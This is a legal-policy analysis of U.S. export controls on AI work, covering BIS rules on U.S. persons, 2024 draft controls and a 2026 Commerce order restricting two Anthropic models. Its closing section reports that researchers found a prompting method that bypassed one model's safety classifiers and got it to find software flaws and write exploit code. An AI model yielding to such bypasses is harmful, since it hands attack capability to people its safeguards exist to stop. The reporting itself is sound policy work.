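**A city police force.** She tunes the model to find people in street-camera footage. She needs no BIS licence for this, though many Americans might find it more troubling than forecasting food for soldiers. An ordinary municipal police force is not part of the armed services, and section 744.6 does not list policing or surveillance. Even if BIS had put the force on the Entity List, she would still need no licence, because the listing would restrict the supply of items under U.S. jurisdiction and she is supplying only her labour.

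Under current rules, only the work for the military-intelligence unit clearly needs a BIS licence. She could start from the same model and use the same amount of computing power in all four cases.

### The 2025 statement on AI training

The policy statement that BIS issued on 13 May 2025 makes the answer for the retailer look less secure. BIS said that certain activities may need a licence under part 744 when there is knowledge that an AI model will serve a weapon of mass destruction or military intelligence, and it described three. Two are supplying advanced chips to companies that will use them to train models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and transferring chips already abroad for that purpose. In the third, a U.S. person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, with knowledge that it "will be used for or may assist the training of AI models"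 for such parties.

The U.S.-person clause on its own would cover the retailer, because the engineer knows that the client is headquartered in China and that her work will help train a model. But the opening condition must also be met, and it is not, because she has no knowledge that the model will serve a weapons programme or military intelligence.

The structure of the statement favours the narrower reading. BIS listed all three activities after a colon, under a sentence that makes knowledge of the forbidden use a condition. A footnote to the word "support" cites the definition in section 744.6(b)(6), which covers only help to the listed uses and users. The clause looks broader than the regulation because it adds "or performs any contract, service, or employment" as though this were separate from support. In the regulation, those words are part of the definition of support.

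BIS's guidance to the chip industry, issued the same day, also suggests that not all model training for Chinese companies is covered. Crowell & Moring reproduces a passage suggesting that customers certify that they will not use chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS explained that these uses included training models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau "where such activities may support" military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That condition would be unnecessary if all training for a Chinese company counted.

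On the narrower reading, the reference to a D:5 headquarters seems redundant. An American who knows that a model will serve a missile programme in or run by a covered country may already need a licence under section 744.6, wherever the client has its headquarters. The best explanation is that BIS meant the reference as a warning sign. A Chinese headquarters does not prove a military use, but BIS wants Americans to investigate before they help such a company train a model.

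Reading the statement more broadly, as a new licence requirement for every contract to train a model for a Chinese company, would also go beyond what it can do in law. BIS can create a licence requirement through an is-informed notice, but in the statement it wrote only that certain activities "may trigger" one.

The D:5 list of countries does not match the regulation's coverage. D:5 has 23 members, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Section 744.22 names military-intelligence bodies in only ten countries, and for countries outside the regulation's military-intelligence list, it covers only the bodies it names. Zimbabwe is in D:5, but the section names none of its agencies. An American who trained a model for a Zimbabwean company, knowing that the country's military intelligence would use it, would meet both the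 clause and the opening condition but would need no licence under the military-intelligence provision of section 744.6.

### How small a job counts

The U.S.-person clause sets no minimum model size and no limit on the number or type of chips. The two activities involving chips cover only advanced ones, in entries such as 3A090.a, but BIS did not repeat this restriction for U.S. persons. The clause's wording gives little support for reading a restriction to advanced chips into it, though one could argue for that reading because the statement begins with a finding about access to such chips.

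A footnote vaguely limits what counts as training. BIS describes training as feeding "large quantities of data into the model" while using algorithms to improve its performance. An engineer who tunes a model on a few hundred examples could say that she is not training it. That argument would not help her if the client were a military-intelligence unit, because section 744.6 itself covers any service and does not use the word "training". For the same reason, an American who only runs a finished model for the unit could need a licence, although the clause does not mention running models.

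In its industry guidance, BIS also told chip suppliers to look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because these could provide a great deal of computing power for training. BIS used this technical threshold to show suppliers when to investigate further. The legal duty depends on the user and the use, so a smaller data centre can still be part of a violation.

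### How export lawyers read the statement

Most law firms that analysed the statement kept its opening condition. Arnold & Porter wrote that the U.S.-person clause concerns training "for WMD or military-intelligence purposes". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* also kept the condition and treated the listed activities as signals for further due diligence. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* gives a more alarming example, in which a service that helps train a model for a company headquartered in China may need a licence.

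Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* gives the most practical account. A company would first ask whether its chips or services will help train a model for a customer based in a D:5 country. If so, it has a red flag to investigate. It would then ask whether, given that red flag, it has knowledge that the model will serve military intelligence or a weapon of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster warns that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring an enforcement action.

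On this account, the engineer may work for the retailer, but she should ask what the model is for and keep a record of the answer. A retailer has an obvious reason to want a model that recommends shoes. If it asked her to make the model recognise warships, she would have to resolve the discrepancy between that request and the retailer's business before continuing.

Other summaries make the control sound broader. Mayer Brown (2025) described the risk as providing access to chips when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that they will train models for parties in countries of concern, without mentioning the condition about weapons or military intelligence. WilmerHale included the condition in its main account but not in its closing forecast that BIS would step up enforcement against services that assist training for Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring left it out of its opening summary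 but included it in the detailed account. The firms seem to have omitted the condition for brevity rather than because they disagree about the law.

The firms agree that BIS wanted to make it harder to plead ignorance. WilmerHale wrote that the three guidance documents BIS issued that day "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters even though they are not regulations. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) stressed that wilful blindness to a likely violation can create liability. But BIS found only that access to chips for training "has the potential" to enable forbidden uses in D:5 countries. That finding gives an American a reason to ask questions, but it falls well short of establishing a high probability that a particular customer is working for military intelligence.

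BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for D:5 or Macau parties, even if the companies had broken no rule. Arnold & Porter noted that this could penalise a company that lacked the required knowledge or had no other connection to U.S. jurisdiction. A cautious foreign data-centre operator might therefore turn away Chinese customers it could lawfully serve.

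### Whether the statement still stands

The statement probably still represents BIS's position. BIS issued it the same day it confirmed that it would not enforce the 2025 AI diffusion framework, but the statement relies on part 744, not on that framework.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese and other D:5 companies anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The location of the parent company's headquarters is enough to require a licence, whether or not the exporter knows of any military use. BIS has written no such rule for the services of U.S. persons.

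The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres goes further, but it also controls items. The freelance engineer exports no chips, so the rule's licence requirement does not apply to her. In its summary of the rule, BIS did not mention withdrawing the 2025 statement.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, from the new data-centre requirement because it thought they did not pose the same threat. Under the broad reading of the 2025 statement, the engineer would need a licence to tune a retailer's recommender even briefly, although the exemption would let a foreign data centre supply the same system with large amounts of computing power. The exemption does not apply to section 744.6, but it makes the broad reading harder to defend.

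## The 2022 chip rule and the 2024 proposal to widen the control

In October 2022, BIS used its power under section 744.6(c) to require a licence for activity that "could involve" forbidden support. It created this new duty to stop U.S. persons from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. In its May 2025 statement on AI training, by contrast, BIS warned Americans about duties they already had.

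### Acting without knowledge of the end use

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explained that the ordinary control on U.S. persons was weak in China because it generally applies only when the person knows about the forbidden use. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, which makes such knowledge hard to get. An engineer who repairs a machine in a chip plant may be unable to tell whether the chips will go into phones or into a computer that simulates warheads. BIS decided to require a licence even when the engineer does not know how the chips will be used.

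BIS reasoned that faster chips help with the heavy calculations needed to model nuclear explosions and missiles, so an American who helps make them could be supporting a weapons programme. It had some evidence for this. Years earlier, it had put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because U.S. officials believed its supercomputers were used for work on nuclear explosives.

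The argument is broad, because computing power helps with almost everything. Weinstein and Wolf wrote in their CSET article that BIS had legally treated help with advanced chips the same as help with nuclear weapons, and they left open whether it should have. BIS could use a similar argument about training AI models as the legal basis for an AI rule under the same paragraph, but it would still have to describe the work it was forbidding.

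### The three controlled activities

The restriction took effect on 12 October 2022. BIS first wrote it as nine activities and later condensed them. The eCFR text of August 2026 has three, all involving items outside the EAR, because other sections control the rest:

- supplying or servicing any item for making or developing chips at a plant that the person knows produces advanced ones;
- supplying or servicing specialised chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology for a plant that produces chips, when the person does not know whether any of them are advanced;
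- supplying or servicing certain listed chipmaking tools and related technology, whatever the use and whoever the user.

At a plant known to make advanced chips, the control covers even an ordinary pump that will be used in production. If an American doesn't know the plant's technical level, the control covers only specialised items. She needs a licence for those because she lacks that knowledge, whereas paragraph (b) requires a licence because of what she knows.

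The original rule applied to plants located in China. The current text covers Macau and all D:5 countries, and for the first two activities the plant must belong to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of those places. A Korean company's factory in China therefore no longer counts for those two. BIS also limited the requirement for servicing the listed tools to plants that make advanced chips.

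BIS presumes denial for most applications involving companies from these countries. It decides case by case in some circumstances, such as when an uncontrolled item could perform the same function as the controlled one.

### Who needs the licence

In 2022 the rule also covered anyone "facilitating" a shipment, which could have included a clerk who booked the freight. BIS published its first answers to common questions on 28 October, just over two weeks after the restriction took effect. Their topics included the restrictions on U.S. persons and the meaning of a fabrication "facility", according to the National Law Review.

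The current text covers people who authorise the shipment or transfer of an item, deliver it, or service it. It excludes clerical work, such as preparing financial documents, and other work that only carries out a decision to approve a shipment. Assembling, testing or packaging finished chips does not count as production if it leaves their technical level unchanged.

BIS also excluded individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which contain close export-control partners, provided the employer is not majority-owned by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. An American technician employed by a Dutch toolmaker can therefore repair a machine at an advanced Chinese plant without a BIS licence, but she needs one if the plant hires her directly. A freelancer may need a licence to work for one client but not for another. American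 companies themselves remain covered.

This exclusion protects Americans' jobs at allied companies, a concern after some American staff withdrew from Chinese chip plants in late 2022. It also lets a Chinese plant still get an American's help through a Dutch or Japanese supplier, unless the supplier's government objects.

### The technical threshold did not go away

The first two activities depend on what counts as an advanced chip. BIS's 2022 definition covered a plant making any of the following:

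- logic chips, which do calculations, with non-planar transistors or a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less;
- NAND memory chips, which store data, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM chips, which hold data a computer is working on, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a non-planar transistor is one built upwards from the silicon surface instead of flat. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip. The control on listed tools doesn't use these numbers, but it does depend on technical descriptions from the Commerce Control List.

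BIS had thus moved the threshold from the item to the activity. It no longer needed jurisdiction over the machine or proof that the U.S. person knew about a weapons programme. But it still had to specify which factories were off limits, and it did so with measurements much like those in a list entry. A U.S.-person control of this kind is a poor substitute for a technical threshold because it still relies on one to define which activities it covers.

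The threshold also has to be kept up to date in the same way. BIS amended section 744.6 on five more dates between January 2023 and January 2025, although some of the changes had other purposes, such as adding Macau. In December 2024 it revised the DRAM criteria. A client note from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, links the revision to three-dimensional stacking and other ways of fitting more memory into a chip. Half-pitch is a poor measure of progress once manufacturers can gain capacity by building upwards. Training compute has the same fault as a measure of AI models, and it goes out of date faster.

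### What an AI version would have to define

A direct copy of the chip rule would forbid Americans to help a Chinese laboratory that trains advanced AI models. BIS would first have to define an advanced model. If it set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the rule would have the same problems as ECCN 4E091. An American hired for three months to clean a foreign laboratory's data might also be unable to tell whether the rule applied, because such a worker probably can't see the laboratory's records of training compute.

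BIS dealt with a similar problem in chipmaking by requiring a licence when the American does not know how advanced the plant is. This default works fairly well because it covers only specialised goods that few people outside the chip industry handle. AI developers mostly use general programming tools, many of them free to download. A default rule for AI would therefore either cover a great deal of routine software work or apply only to the most specialised input, advanced chips, which BIS can already measure.

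The place is also harder to define. A chip plant is a building with production lines, and its technical level changes slowly. An AI laboratory can rent computers in another country, train a small model one month and a very large one the next, and employ people who never visit the laboratory or the computers.

BIS would also have to define what counts as help. The chip rule applies to people who authorise, deliver or service an item. Software is an item, so an American who sends training code to a laboratory delivers one. But an American who explains on a call why a training run keeps failing may help the laboratory more without delivering or servicing anything. To cover such advice, BIS would need a definition closer to the broad one of support in paragraph (b).

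BIS could restrict the help that U.S. persons give to particular users, and so avoid having to define an advanced model. Congress gave BIS wider authority to do this two months after the chip rule.

### The December 2022 amendment

BIS first restricted the activities of U.S. persons in 1991, in connection with weapons of mass destruction and missiles. Congress extended the legal authority to foreign military intelligence in 2018, and in December 2022 to work for foreign military, security and intelligence services more broadly. The 2022 extension began as an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, according to the WTTL trade newsletter report *BIS Proposes Security Changes*.

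BIS read the amended statute as requiring the President to impose such controls, but took 19 months to propose any. On 29 July 2024 it published two draft rules, one on armies and intelligence agencies and one on police and other security services. These drafts are the fullest attempt at the kind of rule Weinstein and Wolf had in mind, although BIS did not write them specifically for AI.

### The users in the 2024 drafts

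The drafts' controls on U.S. persons described four kinds of user and one kind of work. None of the descriptions included a technical threshold for AI.

| User or work | What it covers | Where | Must BIS name the user first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military end user | Armed services, national guards and anyone performing their functions, including mercenaries | Macau and D:5 | No |
| Military production | Work on specifically military items, or on any other item the person knows is for a military end user | Macau and D:5 | No |
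| Military-support end user | Companies and others whose work supports military items | Wherever BIS lists them | Yes |
| Intelligence end user | Government intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance bodies, and others performing functions for them | 45 countries and territories | No |
| Foreign-security end user | Bodies with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and others doing such work | Wherever BIS lists them | Yes |

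Where BIS had to name the user, it would do so with a numbered footnote on the Entity List, so an American could check the list instead of investigating the client. For companies that support the military, the restriction would cover only help with the items specified in their entries.

The intelligence provision had the widest reach. It covered the civilian and military spy agencies of 45 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Vietnam. The nature of the work would matter little. In an example BIS gave, an American would need a licence to provide ordinary office IT services to one of these agencies.

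The military-production provision would have narrowed a gap in the existing control. BIS's examples include helping an electronics company develop chips that a covered country's armed services have ordered. An American who helped a civilian software company build a model for the same customer would be in a similar position if she knew about the order. But she would not need a licence under that provision if the company later sold its model to the army without her knowledge.

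### What would have counted as support

BIS kept its existing definition of support and added exclusions. Americans could provide administrative services such as translation, office space and legal advice. Airlines and shipping lines could carry goods in the ordinary way for users covered by the new provisions. The definition would also exclude work for the U.S. government and activities controlled by the State Department.

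Another exclusion could have removed much of the rule's value for AI. BIS proposed to exclude from "support" activities related to items that fall outside the EAR under a provision covering published software and the results of fundamental research. Weinstein and Wolf had recommended the U.S.-person control partly because it could apply to work with open-source AI. The draft did not settle whether the exclusion would cover an American who adapts an open-weight model for a foreign army. She could argue that her work relates to published software, and BIS could answer that she delivers a new, unpublished model.

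BIS described this exclusion as its longstanding policy on U.S. persons, but the regulation in force includes it only for the chip provisions. If BIS already applies it more widely, even work for a Chinese military-intelligence unit may be lawful without a licence when it involves only an open model. However, the text of paragraph (b) supports the view that such work requires a licence.

### The engineer's army and police clients

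The freelance engineer who forecasts food and clothing needs for a Chinese army depot does not need a BIS licence under current rules. Under the draft, the depot would be part of a military end user, and her forecasts would assist it. She would need a licence unless the exclusion for published software applied, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to her application. If the State Department's draft on defence services, published at the same time, covered the work, she would need State's permission instead.

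The answer for the city police force would change less. A municipal force that can arrest and monitor people fits the companion draft's definition of a foreign-security end user (Federal Register, 2024). But the engineer would need a licence to tune its camera software only if BIS had put that force on the Entity List with the new footnote. For most police forces, she could still do this work without a licence.

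The police draft also proposed list entries for facial-recognition systems and software, with no numerical thresholds. BIS defined the software by its purpose, as "specially designed" to analyse and match faces, voices or fingerprints, and excluded software that only detects people or objects. These entries would not have affected the engineer, whose foreign model and foreign computers are outside BIS's jurisdiction. They show that BIS thought it could describe one narrow AI application without a threshold, much as it had with the satellite-image software in 2020.

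### Objections to the drafts

Some exporters had earlier asked for similar controls. When BIS sought comments on surveillance technology in 2020, 11 of the 22 responses favoured controls on uses and users over controls on listed items, according to the Federal Register. They argued that the technology was too common to list sensibly and that any list would soon be out of date. BIS's 2024 drafts still met strong opposition, much of it to how far they extended controls on goods. One trade group complained that even an American pencil would need a licence to go to a covered military user, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Urges BIS to Scale Back, Clarify Proposed End-User Controls* (2024).

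Several comments show that removing a technical threshold can create a similar problem in defining the user. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked whether a company would become a military-support end user if 0.1 per cent of its sales went to an army, and where the "threshold" was. University export officers asked the same about a Chinese university with thousands of researchers, only a few of whom do military work. The National Foreign Trade Council (2024), a business group, raised the case of military hospitals that treat civilians and take part in drug trials.

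These are good questions about the proposed controls on goods, but they apply less to the controls on U.S. persons. BIS had already limited the control on military support to listed companies, and a hospital that belongs to an army is at least identifiable. The intelligence provision was more open to criticism. BIS explained that it meant to cover outsiders who perform intelligence functions for a spy agency, but the draft text covered outsiders performing any "functions on behalf of" one. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to write the narrower meaning into the rule and to restrict help for intelligence users only if they were listed.

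Many companies wanted lists for another reason. Boeing told BIS that the agency would know better than industry who the military and intelligence users were, and that different exporters investigating the same customer might reach different conclusions. The Semiconductor Industry Association added that some customers remove military references from their English-language websites, and that checking on them could endanger local staff. Lists would solve much of this, but, as with any list of users, an unlisted front company could hire Americans freely until BIS found it.

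The association also objected to the definition of support, because BIS had not explained "facilitating", "assist" or "benefit". It asked for the chip rule's definition, which covers only authorising, delivering and servicing items, and for the chip rule's exclusion for staff of allied companies. These changes would make compliance easier, but the narrower definition would suit AI badly, because much of what an AI specialist offers is advice, which she could give without delivering or servicing anything.

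Both industry groups warned that foreign competitors would be free to do the work that Americans had to refuse. The semiconductor association said it knew of no allied government that had similar rules or planned to adopt them. The trade council feared that employers would avoid hiring Americans and that China might retaliate against individuals.

BIS and industry also disagreed about the number of licence applications. BIS expected the military and intelligence draft to add 150 submissions, while Boeing thought volumes "may rise exponentially". BIS had estimated 1,600 a year for the advanced chips it put on the control list in October 2022. The 150 figure looks low for a draft covering so many users, especially if companies apply as a precaution when they do not need to. But companies that expect a refusal may turn the work down without applying.

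In *UC Comments in Response to 2024-16496*, the University of California supported the military and intelligence draft but asked for clearer definitions and more exclusions for routine academic work.

BIS extended the comment deadline for that draft to 15 October 2024. On 13 August 2026, the eCFR text of section 744.6 included neither draft and had last been amended in January 2025.

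## The June 2026 order to Anthropic, a control with no threshold

In June 2026, when BIS had still not adopted the 2024 drafts, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two AI models. The order identified the models by name and set no threshold for training operations, test scores or any other technical measure.

### From release to reversal

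Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. The company rated that model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the best human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such work, including classifiers, which are small AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber-defence.

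The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign persons included Anthropic's own staff, unless they were citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a customer later alleged in a court complaint that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

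Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The next day a U.S. official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for three groups: organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under control even though it was the version with more safeguards. Officials probably freed Mythos 5 first because they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

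Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

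*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and used export controls only after it refused.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

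This comparison is specific, but Anthropic ran it on its own product after the government had forced that product off the market. Anthropic's second account is also slightly more serious than its first, which did not mention the exploit code. Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so outsiders could compare Anthropic's tests only with Sacks's description.

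Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, experts in the department that issued the order thought highly of the old safeguards, although the department had treated them as inadequate.

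Officials may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes press reports suggesting that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The account rests on one source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. But access by such a group would fit the order's legal grounds much better than a flaw in a public product would.

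### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a person that specific exports of any item subject to the EAR need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or another covered country. The item does not have to be on the Commerce Control List, so BIS did not need an entry like ECCN 4E091.

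The section covers both military-intelligence uses and military-intelligence users, and the government has a stronger case on users. BIS defines the uses as work on munitions and similar items, which may not include breaking into a power company's network, but a Russian military-intelligence unit is a covered user whatever it does with the model.

Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using this ground to restrict every foreign person in the world. A defender of the order could argue that a ban limited to Russian users would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account from any country under a false name. That is a fair argument for checking identities everywhere, but it does little to explain a ban on a known Canadian employee of a known American company, especially under a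 provision about "specific" exports.

Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Although that presumption makes sense for a Russian spy agency, it makes very little sense for the Canadian employee.

The second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, on emerging technologies. This section requires federal agencies to jointly identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would slow its spread, and they must allow public comment. Commerce then controls the identified technologies, and may start with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

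Congress thus expressly allowed control by letter, but it is unclear whether Commerce completed the step before it. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). If it had not, it skipped the stage at which officials would have had to weigh Anthropic's main point, that foreign models could do the same thing. The statute applies interim controls to technology that agencies have already identified, though the government could reasonably argue, as a matter of policy, that such controls are of little use if they have to wait for public comment.

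### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both grounds cover only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. People use Fable 5 by sending a prompt to Anthropic's servers and reading the reply. They never receive the model, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exports anything to them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays where it was.

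For users inside the United States, Anthropic makes a deemed export only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Release* covers inspections that reveal technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges of either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) argues that Fable users get neither, because they never see the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

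According to Mayer Brown, BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing also do not treat remote use of software, like the rental of computing capacity, as an export. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026. In January, the House also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

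The objection is much weaker for Anthropic's foreign staff who handle the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. Lutnick's order therefore had its strongest legal basis where it barred these staff, who included some of the engineers who might have repaired the safeguards. He dropped that part of the order for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

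### The government's best reply

Commerce could concede that the model stays on Anthropic's servers but argue that its answers leave them. Under the EAR, "technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A user who receives instructions for building such an item has received controlled technology, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* provides some evidence for this argument. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading U.S. developers plain questions about weapons. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items the arms-export rules cover. Every model produced information that those rules would probably control in at least one weapon category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The article also argues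 that the developer is the exporter, because it decides who gets access, and that being tricked by a user would not automatically excuse it from civil liability.

This reply makes the failure of a safeguard legally relevant. If Anthropic cannot reliably stop Fable 5 from giving controlled information to foreigners, Commerce can present a temporary ban on all foreign use as a precaution against unlicensed exports. This is the most persuasive defence of the order, but it has two large gaps. Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular kinds of answer, although most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with controlled items. He also did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use. The argument would also justify the same ban on all four developers in the institute's test.

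Commerce could also point to distillation, since a foreign laboratory that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a rival. Anthropic has complained of this. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form a computer runs, to the source code that programmers write, but BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one.

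### The lawsuit

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a U.S. company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to vacate the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

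Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that Congress has exempted from economic sanctions. Commerce cannot use Section 4817, one of the two grounds Lutnick cited for the order, against technology covered by that exemption. The Harvard essay describes the exemption as a limit that the EAR lack, which is therefore only partly right for this order. Legion could have raised the argument directly against the Section 4817 ground, but it would still have had to show that an AI model belongs in the category.

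Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Because the case ended without a judgment, BIS can still send another company a similar letter.

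### What a notice under section 744.6 could have done

Lutnick's order named two products and restricted who could receive them. A U.S.-person control would have restricted what Anthropic, as an American company, did for particular users. Under the order, a Canadian lawyer could not use Fable 5 to check a lease, which Section 744.6 allows. The order did not cover an American in Virginia who used it to write attack software for Russian military intelligence, because she was not a foreign national, but Section 744.6 covers her conduct.

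BIS could instead have sent Anthropic a notice under section 744.6(c)(1), though nobody has reported that officials considered doing so. Judging by the text in the eCFR, BIS would have had to conclude that giving certain users access "could involve" support for a listed weapons programme or military-intelligence body. Support includes services, so the dispute over releases and object code would not have arisen.

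The legal basis would have been stronger but still imperfect. The parts of the definition about the movement of items cover only items outside the EAR, and Fable 5, an American model on American servers, falls under the EAR. BIS would have had to rely on the part about services, which has no such limit.

The table compares the June order with a hypothetical BIS notice requiring Anthropic to get a licence before serving anyone who might be working for military intelligence in the countries that section 744.6 covers.

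| User | Licence needed under the June order? | Licence needed under the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian lawyer at a U.S. company | Yes | No |
| Anthropic engineer in California on a work visa | Yes | No |
| Russian military-intelligence unit | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese civilian intelligence agency | Yes | No |
| Criminal gang in Brazil | Yes | No |
| American in Virginia working for the Russian unit | No | Yes |

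If Anthropic knew that it was serving the Russian unit, it would already need a licence under paragraph (b). The notice would add a duty in cases where Anthropic might be serving the unit but did not know it. The notice would not cover civilian intelligence agencies until BIS used its 2022 authority to add them to the regulation.

The main weakness of this approach is that section 744.6 does not cover ordinary crime, such as the Brazilian gang's. The fault Amazon reported worried officials because anyone might use it to attack computer networks. A notice would have suited the rumoured China-linked group better than the gang, provided the group belonged to the military.

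BIS could have drafted the notice more widely by claiming that serving any unidentified foreigner "could involve" support for military intelligence, since any anonymous account might belong to a spy. The notice would then have been nearly as broad as the June order. When BIS relied on the same words for its 2022 chip rule, it at least limited the rule to certain countries and described the plants and tools. A notice covering every foreign user would be hard to reconcile with a section that lists particular weapons, users and places.

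Compliance would also have been difficult, because secret work for military intelligence, unlike nationality, doesn't appear on a passort or any other document. Anthropic would have had to look at where accounts were registered, who paid for them and what their users asked the model to do. It would probably have turned away some innocent customers in China and Russia, but would have had no reason to shut down the service in Canada or the United States.

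### Discretion in place of a standard

The main advantage of a letter is speed. Commerce acted three days after the models came out, while BIS took 18 months to replace a rule it had already stopped enforcing. Hoefer gives the best argument for acting fast, which is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Officials who wait for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. Lutnick could also ease the order quickly when the safeguards improved.

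The same speed made the order far broader in practice than on paper. Anthropic might have built a way to check who its users were if it had been given a few weeks' warning, but it had about 90 minutes and could only turn the models off, including for the American security teams that used them to find and repair flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to reverse the order.

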